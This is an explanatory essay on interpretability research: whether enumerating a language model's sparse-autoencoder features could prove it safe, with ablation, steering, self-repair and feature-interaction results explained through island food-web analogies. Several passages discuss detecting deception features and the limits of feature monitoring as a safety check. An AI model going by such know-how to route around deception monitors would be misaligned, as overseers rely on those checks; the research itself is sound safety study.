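Tests on a sample of inputs cannot show how a network will behave on every other input. Elhage and colleagues hoped to address this with a complete list of features, which would let researchers make claims about everything the network represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this goal enumerative safety and describes it as an "ambitious dream" of guaranteeing that a model will not do dangerous things such as deceive people. Even Olah, who had helped propose it, called it "a vague, highly speculative idea" in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023).

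In its simplest form, enumerative safety means listing a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. Elhage and colleagues did not think this was quite the right test, because they expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too. A model may need a deception feature to follow the plot of a novel, for example. They suggested narrower claims instead, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation). Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking in Claude, and warned that a model that knows about lies does not necessarily tell them.

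A list of features doesn't show how the features affect one another, just as a list of an island's species doesn't show which ones eat which. The list may also be incomplete. The features that Templeton and colleagues found accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activity they studied, leaving up to 35% unexplained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no general theorem shows that the features researchers recover are complete or the only possible set.

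### Descriptions that hold other features fixed

Researchers usually describe a feature by what activates it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a feature for Arabic script in a small language model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active.

Multiplying the feature's direction by the network's output weights shows how much the feature directly raises or lowers each token's logit. This feature mainly raised the logits of Arabic characters.

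Neither description includes effects that pass through other features. In a network with several layers, a feature also changes features in later layers, which affect the output too. These indirect effects hardly matter in the network that Bricken and colleagues studied, because it has only one layer and its features act almost directly on the output. The researchers chose it partly for that reason, and cautioned that their results might not carry over to networks with more layers.

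A network with two features is enough to show the problem. Let *L* be the logit of some word. Features *c* and *r* both lower it, but *c* also suppresses *r*, which is in a later layer:

*L* = 2 − 0.5*c* − *r*

*r* = max(0, 1.5 − *c*)

The second line means that *r* equals 1.5 − *c* but cannot fall below zero. If *c* is 1 on some input, then *r* is 0.5 and *L* is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The table shows the effect of removing one or both features.

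| Situation | *c* | *r* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network running normally | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *c* removed, *r* held at 0.5 (direct push only) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| *c* removed, *r* free to respond | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| *r* removed | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Removing *c* lowers *L* from 1 to 0.5, although the direct effect alone predicts a rise to 1.5. *L* falls because *r* rises once *c* is no longer suppressing it. The direct effect of *c* on *L* is −0.5 and the indirect effect through *r* is (−1) × (−1) = +1, so the net effect is +0.5. Mesopredator release has the same structure, with *c* as the cats, *r* as the rats and *L* as the birds. In both cases, the prediction gets the direction wrong because it leaves out the indirect effect.

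Real language models have similar gaps between direct and total effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compared the direct effect of a network's parts with the total effect of removing them, and found that the two agreed much less than one would expect.

Descriptions based on activation can also miss effects that begin earlier in a text. Some scores for choosing features use only the features active on the last token, but a feature that is active earlier can still influence the output through later layers. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports 217 cases in which such a score implied that removing a feature would have little or no effect, although the estimated effect was not negligible. In 213 of them, the feature was never active on the last token.

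### Ablation and steering in the running network

To ablate a feature, researchers subtract its contribution, *f*₁*d*₁ for the first feature, from the activity and run the later layers on what remains. The later features can respond, so the change in the output includes the feature's indirect effects as well as its direct one. This is like removing the cats from a real island and seeing what happens to the birds. In the two-feature network, researchers can get the correct answer of 0.5 by ablating *c*, even if they don't know that *r* exists.

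The result does not show which path carried the effect, just as a fall in bird numbers does not show that rats were responsible. Ecologists cannot hold an island's rat population at exactly its old number, but researchers studying a network can ablate *c* again while holding *r* at its normal value of 0.5. If *L* now rises to 1.5 instead of falling, the original drop must have come through *r*.

If suppressing a feature has little effect, the feature may do little, or several features may contribute to the same output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that suppressing single features barely changed an image classifier's output, and concluded that the evidence was spread over several features and parts of the image. The result also depends on how the autoencoder divides the network's activity into features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across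 Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares autoencoders trained from different random starting points. It uses up to eight features from one autoencoder to reproduce a single feature from another, because a concept that is one feature in one autoencoder may be split across several in another.

Researchers can also steer a network by setting a feature to a chosen value, usually far above or below normal. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the bridge.

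Steering can show that a feature causes a behaviour as well as responding to it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that is active on errors in computer code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but this activity alone did not show that the feature affected the output. When the researchers gave the model correct code and set the feature to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message. When they gave it faulty code and set the feature to a large negative value, the model gave the output that correct code would have produced.

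Strong steering can mislead researchers about what a feature does at ordinary strengths. In the two-feature network, raising *c* from 1 to 1.5 raises *L* from 1 to 1.25. By then *r* is zero, so raising *c* further only lowers *L*, which is −0.5 when *c* is 5. A researcher who tried only *c* = 5 would conclude that *c* works against the word, although *c* supports the word at normal strength. Similarly, cats in the earlier model help birds until the rats are gone and only harm the birds after that.

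Very strong steering may also break the network. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that suppressing any one of three features strongly enough ruined a model's explanation of how an engine works. The breakdown was therefore poor evidence of what any one of the features represents.

### Why separate ablations do not add up

A researcher who has ablated every feature separately still does not know what happens when two of them are removed together. Suppose that either of two features, *a* and *b*, is enough to produce some output *y*:

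*y* = *a* + *b* − *ab*

With both features at 1, *y* is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Ablating either feature alone leaves *y* at 1, because the other is still there, but ablating both takes *y* from 1 to 0. Adding the two separate effects gives 0, which wrongly suggests that neither feature matters.

The pairwise interaction measures this discrepancy. Let *f*(both) be the output with both features present, *f*(*a* only) the output with *b* ablated, and so on. The interaction is then

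*f*(both) − *f*(*a* only) − *f*(*b* only) + *f*(neither)

which here is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. It is exactly the error that comes from adding up separate ablations:

change from ablating both = change from ablating *a* + change from ablating *b* + interaction

For the redundant features, this gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The next table applies the formula to the two networks above and to a third, *y* = *ab*, in which the output needs both features.

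| Network | Both present | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy, *y* = *a* + *b* − *ab* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Suppression, *c* and *r* | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | +1 |
| Both needed, *y* = *ab* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

In the suppression network, ablating *c* lowers *L* by 0.5 and ablating *r* raises it by 0.5. Both measurements are correct, but adding them predicts that ablating both would leave *L* unchanged, when *L* actually doubles from 1 to 2.

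When the output needs both features, adding up the effects of separate ablations overstates the joint effect. Ablating either feature lowers *y* by 1, for a sum of 2, but ablating both also lowers it by only 1. *PolySAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder with added terms for combinations of features. A possible example is its term that combines a feature for coffee with a feature for stars, and corresponds to text about Starbucks.

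The word "redundancy" can be confusing because it is used for opposite interactions. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses it for pairs of related features whose joint ablation had less effect than the sum of their separate ablations. In the redundancy network above, joint ablation has more effect than the sum. Reporting the four outputs, or at least the sign of the interaction, is therefore safer than using the word alone.

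Nobody could estimate the interaction between cats and the rabbit virus on Macquarie Island, because the island's history includes only three of the four combinations of each being present or absent. In a neural network, researchers can test all four combinations of two features by running the same input four times, but testing every pair is difficult because there are so many. If 300 features are active on a token, they form 44,850 pairs. An autoencoder with 34 million features has more than 500 trillion possible pairs, before counting groups of three or more.

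The interaction between two features can also depend on which other features are present. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) therefore averages the same formula over many combinations of the other features. An average close to zero can mean that the two features don't interact, or that large positive and negative interactions cancel out.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by ablating a group of features at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that ablating nine features together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. This kind of test can detect redundancy within the group, but it does not show how much each feature contributed, and researchers have to know which features to group.

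Enumerative safety therefore requires more than testing each feature on a list separately. If two redundant features can each produce a harmful output, the output remains when either one is ablated, so both may look irrelevant. If a harmful output needs two features together, each may look harmless on inputs where the other is inactive. Elhage and colleagues suggested narrower claims about circuits, which could cover such cases, but only if researchers can find the relevant connections.

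### When one feature at a time is enough

If interactions between features are small, explaining one feature at a time works well and is much simpler. There are some reasons to expect many interactions to be small. Two features from the same autoencoder can interact on an input only if both are active there, and most features are inactive most of the time. The effects of features in the same layer also add up exactly if everything the network computes after that layer is linear, meaning outputs change in proportion to inputs. Real networks have non-linear steps, but they may behave almost linearly over the range that matters.

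Adding the effects of separate changes also tends to predict their combined effect better when the changes are small. In the redundancy network, halving both *a* and *b* instead of removing them reduces *y* from 1 to 0.75, so the error from adding the separate effects is a quarter as large. Higashi and Nakajima's formula for food webs likewise applies only to small disturbances.

The autoencoder adds features together to rebuild the activity in one layer, but later layers may combine them in other ways, so its formula is no evidence that the features' effects on the output add up. Ma and colleagues therefore measured how much of the variation in a network's output remained unexplained by the best-fitting sum of single-feature effects. The share was about 2% for one model's handling of subject–verb agreement, but 64% when they combined 16 steering features on a set of exam questions. A researcher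 could safely ignore interactions between features only in the first case.

Training may be able to reduce interactions between features. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) added a penalty on interactions when training crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. More of the network's performance then depended on a single dominant feature, but this traded off against how accurately the crosscoder reconstructed the network's activity.

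How small the interactions need to be depends on what the explanation is for. An unexplained share of 2% is good enough for describing what a network usually does. But as Olah points out, machine learning normally deals with average performance, while safety claims concern the worst case. A pair of features that produces a harmful output on very rare inputs would add almost nothing to an average over ordinary inputs.

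## Feature interactions measured in real networks

The clearest evidence that parts of a language model change their output when other parts are removed comes from attention heads, which are larger than single features. Most language models alternate attention layers with MLP layers. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and MLP layers consist of neurons that work on one token at a time. Each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input, and the last step turns the total into logits. A head can therefore change a logit directly, through what it adds to the total, or indirectly, by changing what later layers add.

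### Backup heads in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. The researchers scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56. Three heads, which they called name movers, raised it the most by copying the right name from earlier in the sentence.

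To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps the head's information about grammar but loses the information about which name is right. When they ablated all three name movers together, they were surprised that the score dropped by only 5%, because other heads had started copying the name. They called the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, and the other four had done something different, such as copying both names equally.

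The full explanation was a circuit of 26 heads, including the backups. With every other head ablated, it reached 87% of the model's score. To check that the circuit left nothing out, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the two scores. The scores stayed close when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads at once. But when they built sets one head at a time to make the scores differ as much as possible, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, and random sampling had missed the ones with the largest gaps.

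### How much of an ablation later layers undo

In *The Hydra Effect*, Thomas McGrath and his co-authors looked for the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated each layer in turn by swapping in its output from other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, while the others barely changed. Some later MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds 1 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3.

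Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so makes spares useful. McGrath's team ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They conjectured that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would also make spares useful.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. In one experiment they ablated each head of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, over a million tokens from its training data. They measured the compensation by later parts, which researchers call self-repair, as

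self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the network make up 60% of the 0.5 loss.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, mainly for heads in later layers. It was usually partial and varied greatly between heads, and even between tokens for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a head that supported the correct token made that token more likely. Self-repair did not seem to occur for some types of head.

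Self-repair of more than 100% is like a cat eradication that harms birds, because the response of the other parts outweighs the direct effect of the removal. At 70%, the response only shrinks the change, as if the extra rats killed 70 birds for every 100 that the cats would have killed. Most of the self-repair in these studies is below 100%, so ablation usually shows the direction of a part's effect correctly but understates its size. An engineer who ablates a head to stop a harmful output may find that the output becomes less likely but still occurs, and that it becomes more likely on a few inputs.

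The underestimate is less serious if the aim is only to identify the important heads. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate seldom changes which ones a researcher would include in a circuit. Heads near the cut-off could still be wrongly included or excluded.

### Release, rescaling and redundancy

Only some self-repair happens because a suppressed part becomes active. The table distinguishes this cause from three other reasons why removing a part can do less damage than expected.

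| Cause | What happens after the ablation | Closest equivalent on an island |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A part that the ablated one was suppressing becomes active | Rats increase once the cats are gone |
| Lost target | A part that was cancelling the ablated one's output has less to cancel | Cats starve once the rabbits are gone |
| Rescaling | The last step enlarges everything that remains | None |
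| Redundancy | A second part carries on as before | A second predator that the first never held down |

Backup name movers are the best candidates for release. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads copy names in other kinds of text, so they can copy names but don't in Wang's sentences. When the backups received the running total that the name movers normally read, they began copying names in those sentences too, so something between the two groups of heads must switch them off. That experiment bypassed every layer in between, so it could not identify the cause. However, Wang and colleagues had switched the backups on by ablating only the name movers. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the name movers normally remove the signal that a name still needs copying.

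The structure then matches mesopredator release, except that the effect on the outcome is positive rather than negative. Name mover heads suppress their backups as cats suppress rats, but both sets of heads raise the logit of the correct name, whereas cats and rats both reduce the number of birds.

Self-repair can also occur when ablation removes the target of a suppressing component. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of a word when earlier layers are about to repeat it. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses this prediction, which makes "war" more likely. If researchers ablate the parts that do the copying, the head has nothing to suppress. This head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed the ablation of the three name movers, while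 the backup heads worked by a separate mechanism. The interactions have the same signs as in hyperpredation, since the copying parts activate the head that works against their output, much as rabbits feed the cats that eat birds.

Rushing and Nanda found the same mechanism in single neurons. In one 11,008-neuron layer of Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most compensated for 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But different neurons did this on different prompts, so a researcher could not ablate one fixed set of neurons along with the head.

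Rescaling involves no response by any head or neuron. Before the last step, the network divides the running total by a measure of its overall size. Ablating a head tends to make the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. If *S* is the size before the ablation and *S*′ the size after it, rescaling alone gives

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

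If a logit is 15, a head directly adds 0.5 to it, and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, then the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% difference in size offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount. In either case, some self-repair is a side effect of the ablation method. Setting a head's output to zero changed the size of the total more than substituting its output from another text did, so Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid setting outputs to zero or to hold the divisor fixed.

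Plain redundancy does not count as self-repair under the formula, because the second part contributes the same amount before and after the ablation. The logit falls by the ablated head's full direct effect, but the model may still give the right answer because what remains is enough. Measuring each part's contribution before and after the ablation distinguishes redundancy from release, which checking only whether the answer changed cannot do.

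### Layers that correct each other

An ablation may put a network into a state that no input would produce, so compensation after an ablation might be irrelevant to normal use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, therefore first studied undisturbed networks. Using about 100,000 tokens of text, they compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the next layer. Their measure is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, it averaged about −0.2 for neighbouring layers, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

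To check that one layer caused the reversal in the next, the researchers scaled the first layer's output up and down. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition roughly in proportion. When they removed it completely, the next layer sometimes added to the missing direction instead, as in self-repair. The second layer also cancelled some directions almost entirely while reinforcing others.

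Patrawala and colleagues think that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes those that don't fit, but they did not test this idea. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it does not explain the backup name movers there. But the pattern does mean that a feature an autoencoder finds in one layer may have almost no influence two layers later, because the next layer has cancelled it. A list of features compiled from one layer would not show this.

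The correction might also explain why researchers often have to steer features so strongly. The opposition began to weaken only when Patrawala and colleagues more than doubled the first layer's output, so weaker steering might be largely cancelled.

### Side effects of steering one feature

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports how steering changed Claude 3 Sonnet's answers on standard tests. The researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and politics, each at nine settings between −20 and 20. The model's general knowledge scores held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

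Many side effects appeared even within the safe range. One feature was active on discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the model's score for gender bias by 10% and its score for age bias by 13%, although the feature had no obvious connection to age. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected from its label, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature for immigration itself changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

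Setting a feature for multiple perspectives to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. In a brief test, changing the wording of a prompt had side effects about as large as those of steering. The link between abortion and immigration may therefore come from what the model learned about how political opinions go together, rather than from a fault of steering.

A side effect doesn't necessarily show that features interact. The abortion feature might make anti-immigration answers more likely through later features, or it might do so directly, as a cat can eat both petrels and rabbits. The researchers steered only one feature at a time. To show an interaction, they would have had to steer the abortion feature with another feature switched on and then off, and check whether the abortion feature's effect changed. Ma and colleagues' test of combined steering, described in the previous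 section, is better evidence of large interactions.

Later studies checked for side effects more systematically. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering meant to reduce social bias in models before and after fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a model to a purpose. Before fine-tuning, steering suppressed stereotyped answers as intended. After fine-tuning, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the difference could be missed in an overall score. This matters because most models in public use are fine-tuned.

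*SteeringSafety* (2025) calls it entanglement when an intervention on one safety behaviour changes others. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three checks: whether steering preserves the model's general abilities, whether it preserves behaviours close to the target, and whether those behaviours survive a change in the type of input. If steering stops a model from refusing harmless requests, the second check would include whether the model still refuses harmful ones. A general knowledge test like Anthropic's covers only the first check.

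Researchers can also use features to reduce side effects. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) measured which features changed when they steered a model in a given direction. They then chose directions that changed the target feature while disturbing the others as little as possible. Across a range of tasks, this balanced the intended effect against the coherence of the text better than steering a single feature did. The features gave them a list of things to monitor, much as managers monitor rat numbers while removing cats.

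### What attribution graphs add to a list

Steering shows that a feature has distant effects but not how they arise. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* to show the links between features on a particular prompt. They first build a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can contribute to several later layers.

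The graph has a node for each input token, each active feature and each likely output. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. The researchers hold the attention patterns and the rescaling at their values for the prompt, which makes the remaining effects between features linear. The effect along a path is then the product of its edges, and the total effect of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them.

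This is the same calculation as Higashi and Nakajima's formula for food webs, (*I* + *D* + *D*² + …), except that the series ends. In a single run of a network, effects pass only from earlier parts to later ones, so no path can be longer than the network is deep. The series for a food web may go on forever because food webs can have loops.

An attribution graph shows how a model's features affect one another, much as a food web shows which species eat which. It can show that one feature acts through another, and researchers can check this by changing the first feature in the original network. The free software *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs for publicly available models and lets users run such checks. But the graphs leave several things out, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes them as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

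One omission is the reason why a head takes information from one token rather than another, since the original graphs treat attention patterns as given. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain these patterns through pairs of features and add the results to the graphs. Pairs are the natural unit because a head scores each earlier token by multiplying activity at the current token with activity at the earlier one. Writing both as sums of features gives, apart from constants,

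score = sum over all pairs of *f*ᵢ × *g*ⱼ × *w*ᵢⱼ

where *f*ᵢ is the strength of a feature at the current token, *g*ⱼ the strength of a feature at the earlier token, and *w*ᵢⱼ a number that comes from the head's weights. Each term disappears if either of its features is zero. Feature interactions are thus a basic part of how attention works, and no description of single features can replace them.

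Graphs also include error nodes for activity that the features don't capture. An error node can have a large effect on the output, but nobody knows what it stands for.

*circuit-tracer* graphs omit silent features, and this is the omission closest to mesopredator release. The tool computes the effects of features that are not zero on the prompt. If one feature completely suppresses another, the second is zero and missing from the graph, even though it would become active if researchers removed the first. This happens in the two-feature network from the previous section when *c* is 2. The graph would contain only *c*, so researchers using it would predict that ablating *c* raises the output from 1 to 2. In fact, *r* would rise from 0 to 1.5 and the output would fall to 0.5. A food web would be misleading in the same way if it were drawn from a survey of an island where cats had made rats too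 scarce to find.

Researchers can ablate *c* in the original network and compare the result with the graph's prediction. If the two disagree, they can draw a second graph for the ablated network, in which *r* is active. This takes one extra run and one extra graph per feature checked, but it would not reveal a feature that stays inactive until two or more others are removed.

### Searching for interactions

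Attribution graphs start from single effects and link them together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that looks for interactions from the start. Its "features" are pieces of the input, such as words, rather than directions in a network's activity. The method hides different sets of words, records how the output changes each time, and infers which combinations of words are responsible.

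Testing every combination is impractical because a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few interactions are strong. Each run hides a set of words and mixes the effects of many interactions. SPEX chooses these sets so that it can separate out the strong interactions afterwards, using mathematics from the codes that engineers use to recover a message from a noisy signal.

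On three sets of test questions, SPEX recovered interactions better than earlier methods, and it could handle more than 1,000 input features. One set, HotpotQA, requires a model to combine facts from different documents, so strong interactions are expected. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail if interactions are not sparse, and that it may still need too many runs for large models.

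*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that later work achieved similar accuracy to SPEX with a tenth of the runs, which was the goal of the follow-up method *ProxySPEX* (2025). It also notes a weakness in the evidence from HotpotQA, where people listed the words that support each answer but not how those words combine. Agreement with the list shows that SPEX found the right words, not that it combined them correctly. Researchers have also tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

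SPEX treats the network as a black box, and Kang and colleagues suggest combining it with information about the network's internals. In principle, researchers could switch internal features on and off as SPEX does with words. In Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, well within the number SPEX can handle. A search limited to active features would miss any suppressed ones.

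### Can a list of features show that a network is safe?

These results count against the simplest form of enumerative safety, which would list a network's features and check that none is dangerous. Whether a network is safe depends on what all its features do together, and redundant features and backup heads show that this does not follow from what each does alone. A list of harmless features is therefore not enough to show that the network is safe.

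Adding interactions makes the list much longer. Ten million features form about 5 × 10¹³ pairs (10⁷ × 10⁷ / 2). At a million pairs a second, researchers would need about a year and a half to test every pair once on a single input. Testing the roughly 1.7 × 10²⁰ groups of three at the same rate would take about five million years.

Despite this argument, lists could still support the narrower claims about circuits that Elhage and colleagues proposed. A defender could also argue that some harmful behaviour always needs one particular feature. If a model could not deceive anyone without its deception feature, checking that this feature is off would rule out deception regardless of the other features, without any need to test pairs.

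This reply avoids the pair count, but it holds only if there is no second route to the same behaviour. Backup name movers are one such route, and researchers found them only after blocking the first. The reply is also stronger for watching a feature than for ablating it, because watching changes nothing and so cannot release anything.

Most pairs of features may not interact, and several results support this. In *The Hydra Effect*, ablating an attention layer changed few other attention layers. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a network can reproduce the whole network's most likely next tokens. Ma and colleagues found only weak interactions in one model's handling of subject–verb agreement.

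Even if only one pair in a million interacted, ten million features would still have 50 million interacting pairs, and researchers would have to find them. Random tests are a poor way to do this. In Wang's study, random sets of heads suggested that the circuit was complete, but a directed search then found sets for which it failed badly. Kervadec's result covers the most likely tokens, while a safety case must also cover rare ones. Sparsity makes a search possible, but it does not show that undiscovered interactions are harmless.

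The third reply is that researchers can read interactions, such as the numbers *w*ᵢⱼ in the attention formula, from a network's weights without running it on any input. The weights also cover silent features, which attribution graphs omit. Storing one number for each of the 5 × 10¹³ pairs would take about 100 terabytes at two bytes each, which is large but possible. The number of pairs is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, at least for direct links between two features.

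McDougall and colleagues used the weights of one attention head to calculate which tokens it would suppress when it attended to a given token. For 85% of the vocabulary, the attended token was itself among the ten the head lowered most. When they removed everything the head did except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions in ordinary text remained. The weights give the possible links between features, but the researchers could not say exactly when or how strongly the head would act, because the strength of each link on a given input depends on what else is active.

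### How networks differ from islands

Researchers can repeat an experiment on a network by ablating a feature, recording the result and restoring the network exactly, whereas Macquarie's managers could not bring back the cats to see how rabbits would respond with fresh virus.

McGrath et al. describe the two kinds of problem as almost opposites. Researchers studying a neural network know every connection and its exact strength and can read all of the network's activity at once, while planners on islands must guess at most of the links in a food web. But animals such as cats are easy to identify, whereas a network's parameters have no obvious meaning, and researchers still disagree about which parts to treat as units. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, writing on Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability research, compare AI models to living organisms because the mechanisms of both arose without anyone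 programming them.

With these advantages, researchers can measure any interaction they choose, but they still need a way to decide which ones to measure. A safety claim also covers inputs that nobody has run. Most experiments on self-repair concern heads and layers, and *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether features compensate for each other similarly. It is reasonable to expect that some do, since heads and layers act through the features they write, but the 70% figure should not be applied to single features.

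Networks also differ from ecosystems in that a single run has no births, deaths or population feedback. Removing a later part of a network cannot affect an earlier one, whereas a shortage of birds can starve the cats that eat them. A released part reaches its new level within the run, while rats may take a year or more to increase. Networks therefore cannot reproduce the delayed decline in the earlier cat and rat example, where birds increased for about a year before they fell.

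Feedback does appear when a model generates longer text, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next run. A small change in one token can lead to larger changes later. Most of these ablation experiments measure only the next token, so they would not detect this.
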